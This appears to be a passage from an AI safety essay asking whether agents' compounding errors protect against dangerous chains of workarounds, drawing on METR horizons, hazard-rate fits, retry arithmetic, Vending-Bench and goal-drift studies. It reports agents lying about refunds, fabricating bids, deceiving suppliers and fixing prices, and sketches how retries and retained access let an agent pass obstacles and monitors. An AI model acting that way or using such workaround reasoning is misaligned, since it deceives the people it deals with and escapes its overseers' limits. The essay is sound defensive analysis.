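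None of the experiments measured a dangerous chain of actions. On GPQA and MMLU, the models chose among a few given options. On SWE-bench, the agents worked in a minimal command-line environment, and the team recorded which unit tests their code passed but not what else the agents did. The toy optimiser only had to minimise a function. The rise in error-incoherence with length is well supported for tasks like these, but the experiments don't show how many runs would complete five or fifty workarounds in a row.

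## The chance that a chain of steps is completed

A chain of workarounds can fail through simple mistakes, even if the agent never loses its goal. If a dangerous outcome takes many successive steps (premise 1) and the agent may fail at each one, few runs should reach it (premise 4). The chance of completing a long chain can look very small, but it depends on how far a failed step sets the agent back, and a failed workaround often sets it back very little.

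### The compounding formula

Suppose that at each step an agent has a probability *e* of making a mistake that ruins the attempt. It gets through one step with probability 1 − *e*, and through two with probability (1 − *e*)(1 − *e*). For *n* steps:

P(success) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

If *e* is 1%, the agent completes 100 steps about 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. When *e* is small, the chance of success halves roughly every 0.69/*e* steps, or about every 70 steps when *e* is 1% and every 700 when it is 0.1%.

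The machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun used this formula in 2023 to argue that autoregressive language models are doomed. These models write one token at a time, choosing each based on the tokens before it. In LeCun's version, each step is a token, and *e* is the chance that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes him as saying the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

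An older, underlying worry is that a model learns from text that people wrote, but in use has to continue text that it wrote itself, mistakes included. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measures its effect by testing whether the total error grows in proportion to the length of the text, as it would if mistakes only added up, or faster because mistakes cause further mistakes. The study found faster growth, which perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, failed to capture.

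*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a forum post from the debate that followed, reproduces a defence of LeCun that uses a chess example. A model writing a commentary on a game says that a queen has been captured when it is still on the board. Chess books hardly ever contain this mistake, so the model has had little training in recovering from it. It continues as if the queen were gone, and its later moves make less and less sense.

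The same defender complained that halving the error rate merely doubles the length of text a model can write coherently. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw the opposite lesson from the same mathematics. They solve the formula for the number of steps *H* that a model completes with probability *s*, when it gets each step right with probability *p*:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

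For a 50% chance of success, the achievable task length *H* is 69 steps when the per-step success rate *p* is 99%, and 693 steps when *p* is 99.9%. An improvement that looks negligible on a test of single steps therefore makes the achievable task ten times as long. Small gains in per-step reliability can greatly weaken the protection that compounding error provides.

### What the formula assumes

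The multiplication requires that errors be independent, so that the risk at each step is the same whatever happened before. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) points out in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. At the same average error rate, more runs finish without an error if errors cluster. Take a hundred runs of a hundred steps each, with an average error rate of 1%, or about a hundred errors in all. About 37 runs will have no errors if the errors are independent, but 95 will if the errors come twenty to a run.

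The formula also assumes that the agent can't recover. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still describes an early error as one that the model itself cannot roll back, and proposes training models to erase faulty steps. This is right about individual tokens, which a model can't unwrite, but the model can still write a correction. A commenter on the forum post thought this refuted LeCun, since models reason aloud, reach a wrong answer, notice the mistake and end with the right one, so the chance of error can go down as the text gets longer. LeCun's defender accepted this for factual errors, but maintained that long outputs still drift away from anything in the training text. The poster replied that an output doesn't need to resemble human text closely as long as each step makes sense given the last.

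Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes testing the formula against a model with recovery. In that model, a run that goes off track has some chance of returning at each step, for instance because a program checks the work and rejects faulty steps. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of going off track at each step and, once off, a 20% chance of returning at each step. Without recovery, it would have a 0.6% chance of completing 100 steps. With recovery, its chance of being on track after 100 steps is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05), or 80%, and is almost the same after 1,000 steps.

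Finally, the formula counts every step as necessary. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens hardly matter. They cite measurements in which only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context, and they give those key tokens a separate error rate:

P(success) ≈ (1 − *e*_key)^*m* × (1 − *e*_other)^(*n* − *m*)

Here *m* is the number of key tokens. If only 20 tokens in a 1,000-token text matter, each with a 1% error rate, and the model makes no errors on the others, the chance of success is 82%, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 tokens had that error rate. Arbuzov and colleagues expect *m* to grow more slowly than the length of the text. They say they built this model from other people's findings and did not fit it to data, and they leave extending it from tokens to reasoning for future work.

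Their distinction still helps in counting the links of a chain. The hypothetical agent that changed a setting in a second system may have taken ninety actions, but most of them were directory listings and other actions it could have skipped or done differently. It only had to find the key, log in and make the change. If it had a 50% chance of success at each of those three links, it would make the change in one run out of eight. Premise 1 therefore requires a chain with many real obstacles, and a high count of actions is poor evidence that a chain has them.

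### A half-life for agents

Agents are easier to measure than tokens, because testers can give agents whole tasks and see how often they succeed. METR, a research organisation, assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and timed people doing them. It then used each agent's results to estimate a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the agent completes at a given success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a horizon of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%.

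Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant hazard rate could explain these results. The hazard rate is the chance that a run fails in the next stretch of a task, given that it has not failed yet. If this rate is constant, the chance of success falls with task length as radioactive material decays over time, and an agent's 50% horizon is its half-life. This is the same compounding formula, with task length measured in minutes of human work instead of steps.

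Under this rule, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes one-hour tasks 50% of the time completes two-hour tasks 25% of the time. According to *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the 80% horizon is about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon 1/7, the 99% horizon 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon 1/700. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured ratio at 80% was 1/4, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted 1/3 given the noise in the data.

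Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. If all of that carried over to workarounds, it would strongly support premise 4. But he noticed that METR's results for people didn't fit this pattern. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

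### A hazard rate that falls

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a slightly more general curve, the Weibull distribution:

S(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*)

S(*t*) is the chance that an agent completes a task of length *t*. The parameter λ stretches or shrinks the curve, and *k* sets its shape. If *k* is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the model is the same as Ord's earlier one. If *k* is above 1, the hazard rate rises during the task, as it does for a machine wearing out. If *k* is below 1, it falls, so an agent that has survived for a while is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was at the start.

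Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model. Ord was struck that the result was statistically significant in every case. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a more flexible curve always fits at least as well as a simpler one. The values for agents clustered around 0.6 and changed little as models improved, whereas people had a *k* of about 0.37.

For premise 4, the long tasks matter most. At the 50% horizon S is one half, so (*t*/λ)^*k* equals ln 2 there. For a task *x* times as long as the 50% horizon, it follows that

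S = 0.5^(*x*^*k*)

An agent attempting a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon succeeds about 0.1% of the time if the hazard rate is constant, because the exponent is 10. If *k* is 0.6, the exponent is 10^0.6, or about 4, and the agent succeeds about 6% of the time, roughly sixty times as often.

METR uses a third curve, the logistic. The average slope in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) is roughly 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. The table compares what the curves imply. All the figures are calculated from the parameters, not measured.

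| Curve | One-tenth of the 50% horizon | Twice the horizon | Ten times | A hundred times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 93% | 25% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 (agents) | 84% | 35% | 6% | 0.002% |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.37 (people) | 74% | 41% | 20% | 2% |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 88% | 35% | 12% | 2% |

On short tasks, the two newer curves for agents give lower success rates than a constant hazard rate does. An agent whose hazard rate falls fails more often early on, so it will abandon or bungle more short chains than Ord's first model predicts. The first model was far too reassuring about very long chains, which agents are much more likely to complete than it predicts.

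### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

A falling hazard rate in these data doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works, for instance by learning about its surroundings. METR's curve compares success on short tasks with success on long ones, so it can bend even if the risk of failure stays constant within each run.

Ord had pointed out in a footnote to his 2025 essay that some tasks may be easier than others per minute of human work, which would be another explanation. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of ten hours and the other half have a half-life of one hour, and that the hazard rate is constant within each task. Across all tasks, the agent succeeds half the time at about 2.6 hours. At 26 hours it succeeds on about 8% of tasks, close to the Weibull figure, even though its hazard rate doesn't fall during any task. Nearly all the successes at 26 hours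 come from the easier half.

Which explanation is right matters to someone defending one system. If agents become more reliable as a run goes on, one that has got past five obstacles is more dangerous than one that has just begun. If the curve only reflects a mix of easy and hard tasks, an agent's progress mainly shows that the system was badly defended to begin with, and a constant hazard rate would still protect a well-defended one. The distinction matters less to someone estimating how many chains succeed across thousands of systems, because the average includes the badly defended ones either way.

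The estimate for very long tasks is also uncertain because METR's collection contained few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0% on tasks of two to four hours because there were only six of them, mostly cybersecurity contests. With so few tasks, the data can't settle the shape of the curve far from the middle. Hamilton found that the logistic fitted slightly better than the Weibull. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data, but he stresses that nobody knows which is right. At the short-task end, the two curves give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of twenty.

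At a hundred times the 50% horizon, the success rates predicted by the agents' Weibull curve and the logistic differ by a factor of about a thousand. Small changes in *k* matter too. If an agent's *k* were 0.9 instead of 0.6, its success rate at ten times the horizon would be 0.4% instead of 6%. Long chains may almost never succeed, but these data are too limited to establish that.

### What a chain of workarounds needs

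All these curves describe whole tasks with a score at the end. A chain of workarounds is a task that nobody set or scores, and it has three features that make it easier to complete than its length suggests.

An agent can often retry a failed step. If one password doesn't work, it can try another, and if a command returns an error, it can rewrite the command. It also tends to keep any access it has gained, so an agent that has found a key doesn't need to search for it again after a failed login. Nor does it need a plan for the whole chain, because it can work out the next subgoal from each obstacle. If an error message reports a missing permission, for example, the agent knows what to look for.

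Suppose a chain has ten links and each attempt at a link succeeds half the time. If the agent gets *r* attempts at each link and the attempts are independent, it completes each link with probability 1 − 0.5^*r* and the whole chain with probability (1 − 0.5^*r*)^10.

| Attempts allowed per link | Chance of completing ten links |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 99% |

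An agent that gets only one attempt at each step is very unlikely to complete the chain, because the chances of success at each step multiply together. The same agent usually completes the chain if it gets five attempts at each step, even though it is no more competent.

Persistence accounts for much of this. If every failure sent the agent back to the beginning, an agent with an even chance of completing each link would need an average of 2,046 attempts at single links to complete ten in a row. If it keeps its progress after a failure, it needs an average of two attempts per link, or 20 in total.

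Retries help only if the agent's errors vary between attempts. If half of all obstacles are trivial for the agent and the other half are impossible, its first-attempt success rate is still 50%, but its chance of completing ten links stays at 0.1% however often it retries. Real tasks probably fall between this case and one where every retry has a fresh 50% chance of success. If one obstacle in ten is impossible and the overall first-attempt success rate is still 50%, five attempts per link give the agent a 29% chance of completing all ten.

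In Hägele and colleagues' terms, retries remove variance but leave bias. This reverses part of the argument that incoherence acts as a brake, because an agent benefits most from trying again when its failures vary.

The lack of a plan also favours premise 4 in one way. An agent that is only trying to get past the next obstacle isn't looking for anything dangerous, and most workarounds in an ordinary task lead to nothing significant. Ten successful workarounds might only get the agent an unimportant log file. The table gives the chance that a chain of a given length succeeds, but none of these studies estimates how often a successful chain leads to harm. That depends heavily on the agent's task and what the agent can reach while doing it.

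### When an agent cannot try again

Some steps allow only one attempt. An account may lock after a few wrong passwords, or a careless command may delete the only file that contains the key. If one link in the ten-link chain allows a single attempt and the agent gets five attempts at each of the others, its chance of finishing falls from 73% to 38%. With three such links, it falls to 10%. A few single-attempt steps that every chain must include protect a system much better than a long series of obstacles that allow retries.

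Detection works similarly. Suppose each failed attempt has some chance of alerting a person or program that stops the run, but the agent can otherwise retry indefinitely. If that chance is 10% per failure, the agent finishes the ten links 39% of the time, and if it is 50%, less than 2% of the time. Here incompetence does help the defenders, because every failed login is an opportunity to notice the agent, but only if someone is watching for failed logins and acts on them in time.

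The agent may also run out of money, time or permitted actions. If each attempt takes ten actions, a limit of 100 actions allows only ten attempts. The agent must then succeed at every one, so its chance of completing the chain falls back to 0.1%. The chance rises to 59% with a limit of 200 actions and to 98% with a limit of 300. Developers have commercial reasons to set generous limits, because agents also need retries for legitimate work.

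In each of these cases the protection comes from the agent's surroundings. The system's designer decides whether a failed step is final, whether anyone sees it, and how many more steps the agent may take. The agent's error rate matters too, but even a fairly high one stops very few chains when the agent can retry many times without anyone noticing.

### Models that copy their own mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the fifth attempt at a step is no less likely to succeed than the first. Sinha and colleagues tested a similar assumption and found it false for some models.

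One experiment tested whether models could carry out a plan, leaving aside whether they could make one. Each model was given a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no strategy or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best openly available model in the experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

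Accuracy on single turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. An early slip therefore didn't automatically count against later turns, and the drop in accuracy means the models were getting worse at the updates themselves. This is more direct evidence for premise 2 than most of the results on error-incoherence, because it concerns change within a run.

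Accuracy could have fallen because the text in front of the model was getting longer, or because it contained more and more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history was entirely correct, the largest models were still almost perfect, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell, and larger models were no less affected. They call this self-conditioning. A model that learned to continue text in the most likely way tends to add more errors when the text is already full of them.

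This could undermine retries. A failed attempt stays in the agent's record, and if the agent copies its failures, each attempt will be less likely to succeed than the last. Suppose its chance of success at a link falls from 50% on the first attempt to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% on the next four. It would then complete the ten-link chain 19% of the time, compared with 73% if the chance stayed at 50% on all five attempts.

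But the effect disappeared in models that reason before they answer. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to succeed at the task rather than produce likely text, or that the models worked out each turn afresh. Their reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Hiding old turns from models that did not reason also helped, but this is only possible when the task doesn't depend on those turns. Asking models to check their own work was less effective, because they made mistakes while checking and used up their context window.

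Reasoning also let models carry out far more steps in a single turn. The team measured the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the compounding formula held exactly, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. These were the leading models of mid-2025, and time horizons have lengthened considerably since.

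Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more realistic work. They read failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated, and estimated that something like self-conditioning played a part in about 20% of failures on the GAIA benchmark, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The percentages are rough because, as the team admits, judging which steps were correct is subjective in tasks like these.

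The adding task also differs from a workaround in that the model got no feedback when its total was wrong, which probably made it harder to recover. An agent that enters a bad password is refused at once, and the refusal may contain a hint. Repeated failures can still trap the agent in a loop, as in the WebShop example, but it can also use them to rule out approaches.

### A million steps without an error

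A developer who is free to design the process around the model can almost eliminate compounding error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models usually failed beyond five or six disks, which need only 31 or 63 moves.

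The team used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, and had each call make a single move. The call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no other history. For each move, the system collected answers until one led every other by three votes. It discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in these cases.

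If each answer is right with probability *p* and all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, a lead of *v* votes selects the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*v*)

If the error rate is one in a thousand, roughly what the team observed for shorter answers, requiring a lead of three votes reduces it to about one in a billion. Over a million moves, that gives about a 99.9% chance of a perfect solution, compared with practically zero without voting. The actual run contained no errors, although one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

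Conditions were about as favourable as they could be. The researchers supplied the strategy, every move had one correct answer, and the moves were much alike. The model's mistakes were also nearly independent. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong twice. Meyerson and colleagues caution that a single step with an unusually high error rate could make the method fail, and that some important problems may not divide into small enough pieces. They also distinguish execution from insight, and tested only execution. Finding a way round an unexpected obstacle requires at least some insight.

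Voting made little difference when Sinha and colleagues tried it on their adding task. One plausible reason is that the votes were all based on the same long history, so they were likely to share the same errors. Meyerson and colleagues removed the history before taking the vote.

They expect their design to be good for safety, because each call receives only a small part of the task and can affect only that part. This seems right for workarounds. A call that is given only the position of the disks and the next move to make has no stray files to read and no reason to look for any. An ordinary agent has access to the whole record of its run and chooses freely what to do next, which makes it less reliable over a million steps but much better able to improvise a way past ten obstacles.

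## Whether an agent that loses the thread becomes harmless

An agent that can get past ten obstacles by retrying will still sometimes lose track of what it is doing. Under premise 3, such a run then either ends or continues aimlessly without causing harm. That is roughly right when the agent gets stuck, but premise 3 also has to cover long runs that go wrong while the agent keeps working.

The table illustrates four kinds of failure with the invented agent that has to make a test pass without leaving its project folder.

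| What goes wrong | How it happens | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|
| It stalls or loops | It misreads its situation, then repeats something that cannot work or gives up | Lists the same directory forty times |
| It pursues a different goal | Its own recent actions, or messages from other people, outweigh the first instruction | Forgets the test and goes on collecting access keys |
| It loses a rule but keeps the goal | The rule drops out of the agent's record or loses its influence | Leaves the project folder to make the test pass |
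| It builds on unnoticed mistakes | An early error becomes material for later steps | Repairs the program using a settings file it has already corrupted |

All the agents except the stalled one are still taking steps. The one that forgot its rule is closer to the second system than it would have been if it had remembered.

### Stalls and loops

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a job made up of easy tasks, which was difficult only because it was long. Each agent ran a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It had to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices and keep the machine stocked, and a second AI agent did the physical work on request. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, but ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The model saw the latest 30,000 tokens of its record and could keep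 notes. Each model had five runs, most of which used about 25 million tokens.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,217.93. The one person who tried the job worked for five hours and ended with $844.05. But every model had runs that derailed, and in one of Sonnet's the machine didn't sell a single item. On average, Sonnet's sales stopped 82% of the way through a run, while those of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, stopped after 13%.

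The cause was usually a small mistake about when a delivery would arrive. After a supplier confirmed an order and gave an expected delivery date, the agent assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had come, although they might not arrive until later in the day. It told the second agent to stock the machine, got an error, and tried to solve a problem that would have gone away by itself. In its shortest run, Sonnet decided that the business had failed and announced its closure. It then treated the continuing $2 fee as a cybercrime and tried to report it to the FBI. The software kept reminding Sonnet to carry on, but it eventually stopped giving substantive replies. In another run, o3-mini began typing the names of its tools instead of calling them, and achieved nothing for about 1,300 messages.

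These runs are good evidence for premise 3. The lowest final net worth of any Sonnet run was $476, a loss of $24. An agent that can no longer call its tools also can't log in to anything.

Whether a loop is harmless depends on the action the agent keeps repeating, and some of the other derailed runs are less reassuring. Haiku checked its inventory once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It wrote to the supplier every day with growing threats, until it was giving one second's notice of legal action and demanding $30,926.50. The vending business had stalled completely, but a real supplier would have been harassed.

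An agent can also recover from a stall. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, after narrating its own despair as a story for a while, it inferred from the date on an old email that its goods had arrived. It restocked the machine and made some sales. The automatic reminders probably helped, and a company that wants its agents to finish their work has a reason to add something similar. An agent that stalls partway through a chain of workarounds may therefore resume it later, with whatever access it had already gained.

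A defender also cannot predict when the stall will come. Sales did not reliably stop around the time the 30,000-token memory filled up, as they should have if a full memory were the cause. On average, Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after the memory filled up and Haiku's stopped 24 days before, and the correlation between the two dates across the models was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini did worse when Backlund and Petersson gave it a larger memory.

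### Newer models in the same business

Andon Labs, which made the test, has since released a harder version. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each run simulates a year of business and includes hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, $5,478.16, until Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,017.59, as *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports. Claude Opus 5 then raised the record to $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, so the agents are still far from running the business well.

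An average balance doesn't show how often an agent collapsed. An average of $8,000 could also come from four runs that end with $10,000 and one that ends with nothing. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a newer benchmark of the same kind, says that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Learning why requires accounts of what the agents did, and the accounts from 2026 are mostly about something other than collapse.

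Opus 4.6 told a customer that it had processed a refund when it hadn't. It also tried to coordinate prices with competitors and deceived suppliers about its purchase history. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how Claude Fable 5 invented a rival quote to get a lower price from a supplier, and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. (The press links Opus 5's record balance to a contest between agents, but the figure is an average, which looks like the score for agents that work alone, so the record and some of the misconduct may come from different tests.) Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals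 in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which competed against Opus 5, proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

A cartel is hard for an incoherent agent to run, because the agent has to remember what it agreed, with whom, and what the other members are charging. Haiku could not have done this when it kept sending angry emails to a supplier that had already delivered.

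The simulation's instructions tell the agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance, so an agent that fixes prices is still pursuing its goal, and this isn't evidence of drift. As TechRepublic stresses, the result also comes from a simulation and doesn't prove that Opus 5 would do the same in a live business. Newer models haven't simply got worse, either. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Opus 4.8 had dropped all the reported kinds of misconduct except price-fixing, which it did less often than its predecessors, though its business results were also poorer. Staying coherent for a simulated year therefore doesn't force an agent to misbehave. But in the failures that now attract attention on this benchmark, the agent stayed coherent throughout, and premise 3 offers no protection against those.

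### Pursuing a different goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how far agents drift from a goal given at the start. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund, trading over a series of quarters. Its first instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In some runs it received news articles and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as profit, but contained no order to switch.

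The team sorted the shares into those that suited the original goal and those that suited the competing one. It then compared each test run with an undisturbed one:

Drift = φ_baseline − φ_test

Here φ is the share of available money the agent put into investments that suited its original goal. If an agent invests 80% that way when left alone and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. The maximum drift is 1, and a negative result counts as 0.

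With a plainly worded goal, drift under pressure ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit. The more capable models were no safer in the profit version, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both ended above 0.9 and the smaller Haiku and GPT-4o mini ended between 0.5 and 0.6. Telling the agents that this was their only goal reduced drift significantly in every case. The score partly reflects money the agent left idle, so not every agent that drifted was actively doing the wrong thing. But those that bought the wrong shares still had their trading tools and kept using them.

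A second experiment is closer to a workaround. The agent was instructed to pursue profit first, as a means, and to return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. An agent that needs a key to make a test pass must similarly adopt a temporary goal and later drop it. GPT-4o mini had trouble giving up the profit goal after only 16 quarters. Sonnet, after as many as 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, always directed its new investments correctly, and at worst was a little slow to sell its old shares. In all the models, failing to sell old shares was more common than misdirecting new investments. The equivalent for a workaround would be an agent that returns to its proper task but keeps the access it gained.

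To find out why this happened, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole profit-seeking phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Drift was mostly far lower, so distance from the original instruction explained little of it. They then restored the phase but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of these replies. They concluded that agents tend to continue the pattern of their own past actions, much as the models in the adding experiment copied their own mistakes. But they call this result only suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

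If the researchers are right about the cause of drift, it offers little protection against dangerous chains of action. An agent whose last forty actions were attempts to gain access to a system would tend to try again, even after the original reason had gone. This is an extrapolation from a trading game with four models from 2024. The researchers advise against using the test to compare later models, since Sonnet was already close to perfect on the harder settings. The experiments are more useful for explaining how drift works than for estimating how much current agents drift.

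### Losing a rule but keeping the goal

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out a mailbox but to check with them before deleting anything. After a few thousand emails, the record of the run is too long for the model, so the software replaces the older part with a summary, a step developers call compaction. The summary includes the goal of a tidy mailbox and a list of the folders already dealt with, but omits the instruction to ask. From then on, each deletion seems like a sensible step towards that goal, and nothing in the model's input indicates that it should ask first.

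A goal seems more likely than a prohibition to survive summarization. Almost every action in the record refers to the goal, while a prohibition that the agent has obeyed leaves hardly any trace. A dropped prohibition is lost permanently if the software writes each summary from the one before. If each summary has a 2% chance of dropping the prohibition, it will be gone in 18% of runs after ten summaries and in 40% after 25.

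More reasoning can make this worse. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model used about five times as many reasoning tokens on its maximum effort setting as on its high setting, and that its record went through more than twice as many compactions. Thinking hard about each step may well improve it, but it also pushes the original instructions through more summaries.

A rule can also stay in the text but lose its influence, as the forum post on three failure modes proposed. The post suggested testing for this by repeating the rule just before the harmful action, but that would restrain the agent whether the rule was missing or had lost its influence. Checking the exact text the model received would show which had happened. In *Long-running AI agents quietly drop compliance rules*, Anand (2026) combines the two mechanisms in a scenario where an agent checks company data for days and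 stops applying the company's rules on day nine, without triggering an alert. He attributes this to attention thinning out as the text grows, but the scenario is hypothetical and he offers no measurements. The single-token experiment is some evidence against his explanation, since a long stretch of filler caused little drift in most models, although a token repeated thousands of times is probably much easier to ignore than days of real work.

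Anand recommends enforcing the rules with a program separate from the model that checks each action and blocks the forbidden ones. This should work whichever mechanism causes the failure, but someone has to state each rule exactly, which is easy for "no deletion without confirmation" and hard for "don't do anything the user would object to". Without such a program, this kind of incoherence removes a restraint on the agent while leaving all of its skill and its goal intact.

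### Mistakes that nobody notices

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured what happens when models keep working on top of their own errors. They collected documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and crystallography files. They gave a model an editing instruction and then, in a fresh session, an instruction that undid it. For example, the model had to split a ledger into separate files by expense type, then merge them again in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference is damage. Ten of these round trips make 20 interactions.

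For each field, the team wrote a program that compares content and ignores wording. If a recipe comes back with 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g, the model's score doesn't drop, but 800 g lowers the score a lot.

After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9 out of 100, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.1 and GPT 5.4 scored 71.5, so these leading models had damaged about a quarter of the content on average. Across all 19 models, the loss was about half. In a longer test, GPT 5.4 fell below 60 by the hundredth interaction, and the damage slowed without levelling off. The loss depended heavily on the kind of document, and 17 of the 19 models lost practically nothing with Python code.

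About 80% of the damage came from large failures, in which a model got through several round trips almost perfectly and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one. For Opus 4.6, 13.7% of runs had a large failure on the first round trip. If the risk had been the same on every round trip, 77% of runs would have had one by the tenth, but only 50% did. So the failures probably cluster in certain documents and tasks. Similarly, the mix of easy and hard tasks may explain the falling hazard rate in METR's data.

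The design of the experiment partly explains why nothing stopped the process. Each session started from the current document, so the model had no earlier version to compare it with. An agent that keeps its whole record might notice that a figure had changed. But when Laban and colleagues gave four models simple tools to read and write files and run code, the final scores were about six points lower on average than without them. They say this wasn't an optimised agent system.

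Laban told IT Brew that the figures come from a deliberate stress test and "do not reflect business outcomes or user satisfaction". They don't show that an office using these models would lose a quarter of its files. The form of the damage is more worrying. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly left it in place but made it wrong. A reader may well notice a missing page of the accounts, but is much less likely to notice a payment moved to the wrong category.

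Mistakes like these also do less to stop a chain of workarounds than one might hope, because a mistake stops the chain only if it affects something a later step depends on. For example, an agent that has garbled a ledger can still use the key it found.

### Accidents in a single step

Three of the four failures leave the agent active, so the comparison Hägele and colleagues draw with industrial accidents is worth taking literally. A distracted plant operator can cause a disaster without any plan, because the controls are already at hand. An agent with wide permissions is in the same position. If it is allowed to delete a database, it can do so without first completing a chain of actions.

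Suppose an agent takes 300 actions in a run, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of being a destructive command that the agent has permission to give. About 0.3% of runs will include such a command. If an agent instead has to complete a dangerous chain of ten steps, with one attempt and a 50% chance of success at each, it will finish about 0.1% of the time, a third as often. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the two risks can move in opposite directions, since a more erratic agent will complete fewer chains and is likely to give more senseless commands.

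People who see incoherence as a protection can reasonably reply that accidents are bounded and visible, while a completed chain may be neither. An accident can only use the permissions the agent already has, and whoever chose those permissions can reduce them or back up whatever they put at risk. The derailed vending agent running on Haiku, for example, could threaten a supplier with legal destruction but had no means of suing. A chain of workarounds gives the agent access that nobody granted, so it can get past every limit the operator thought to set.

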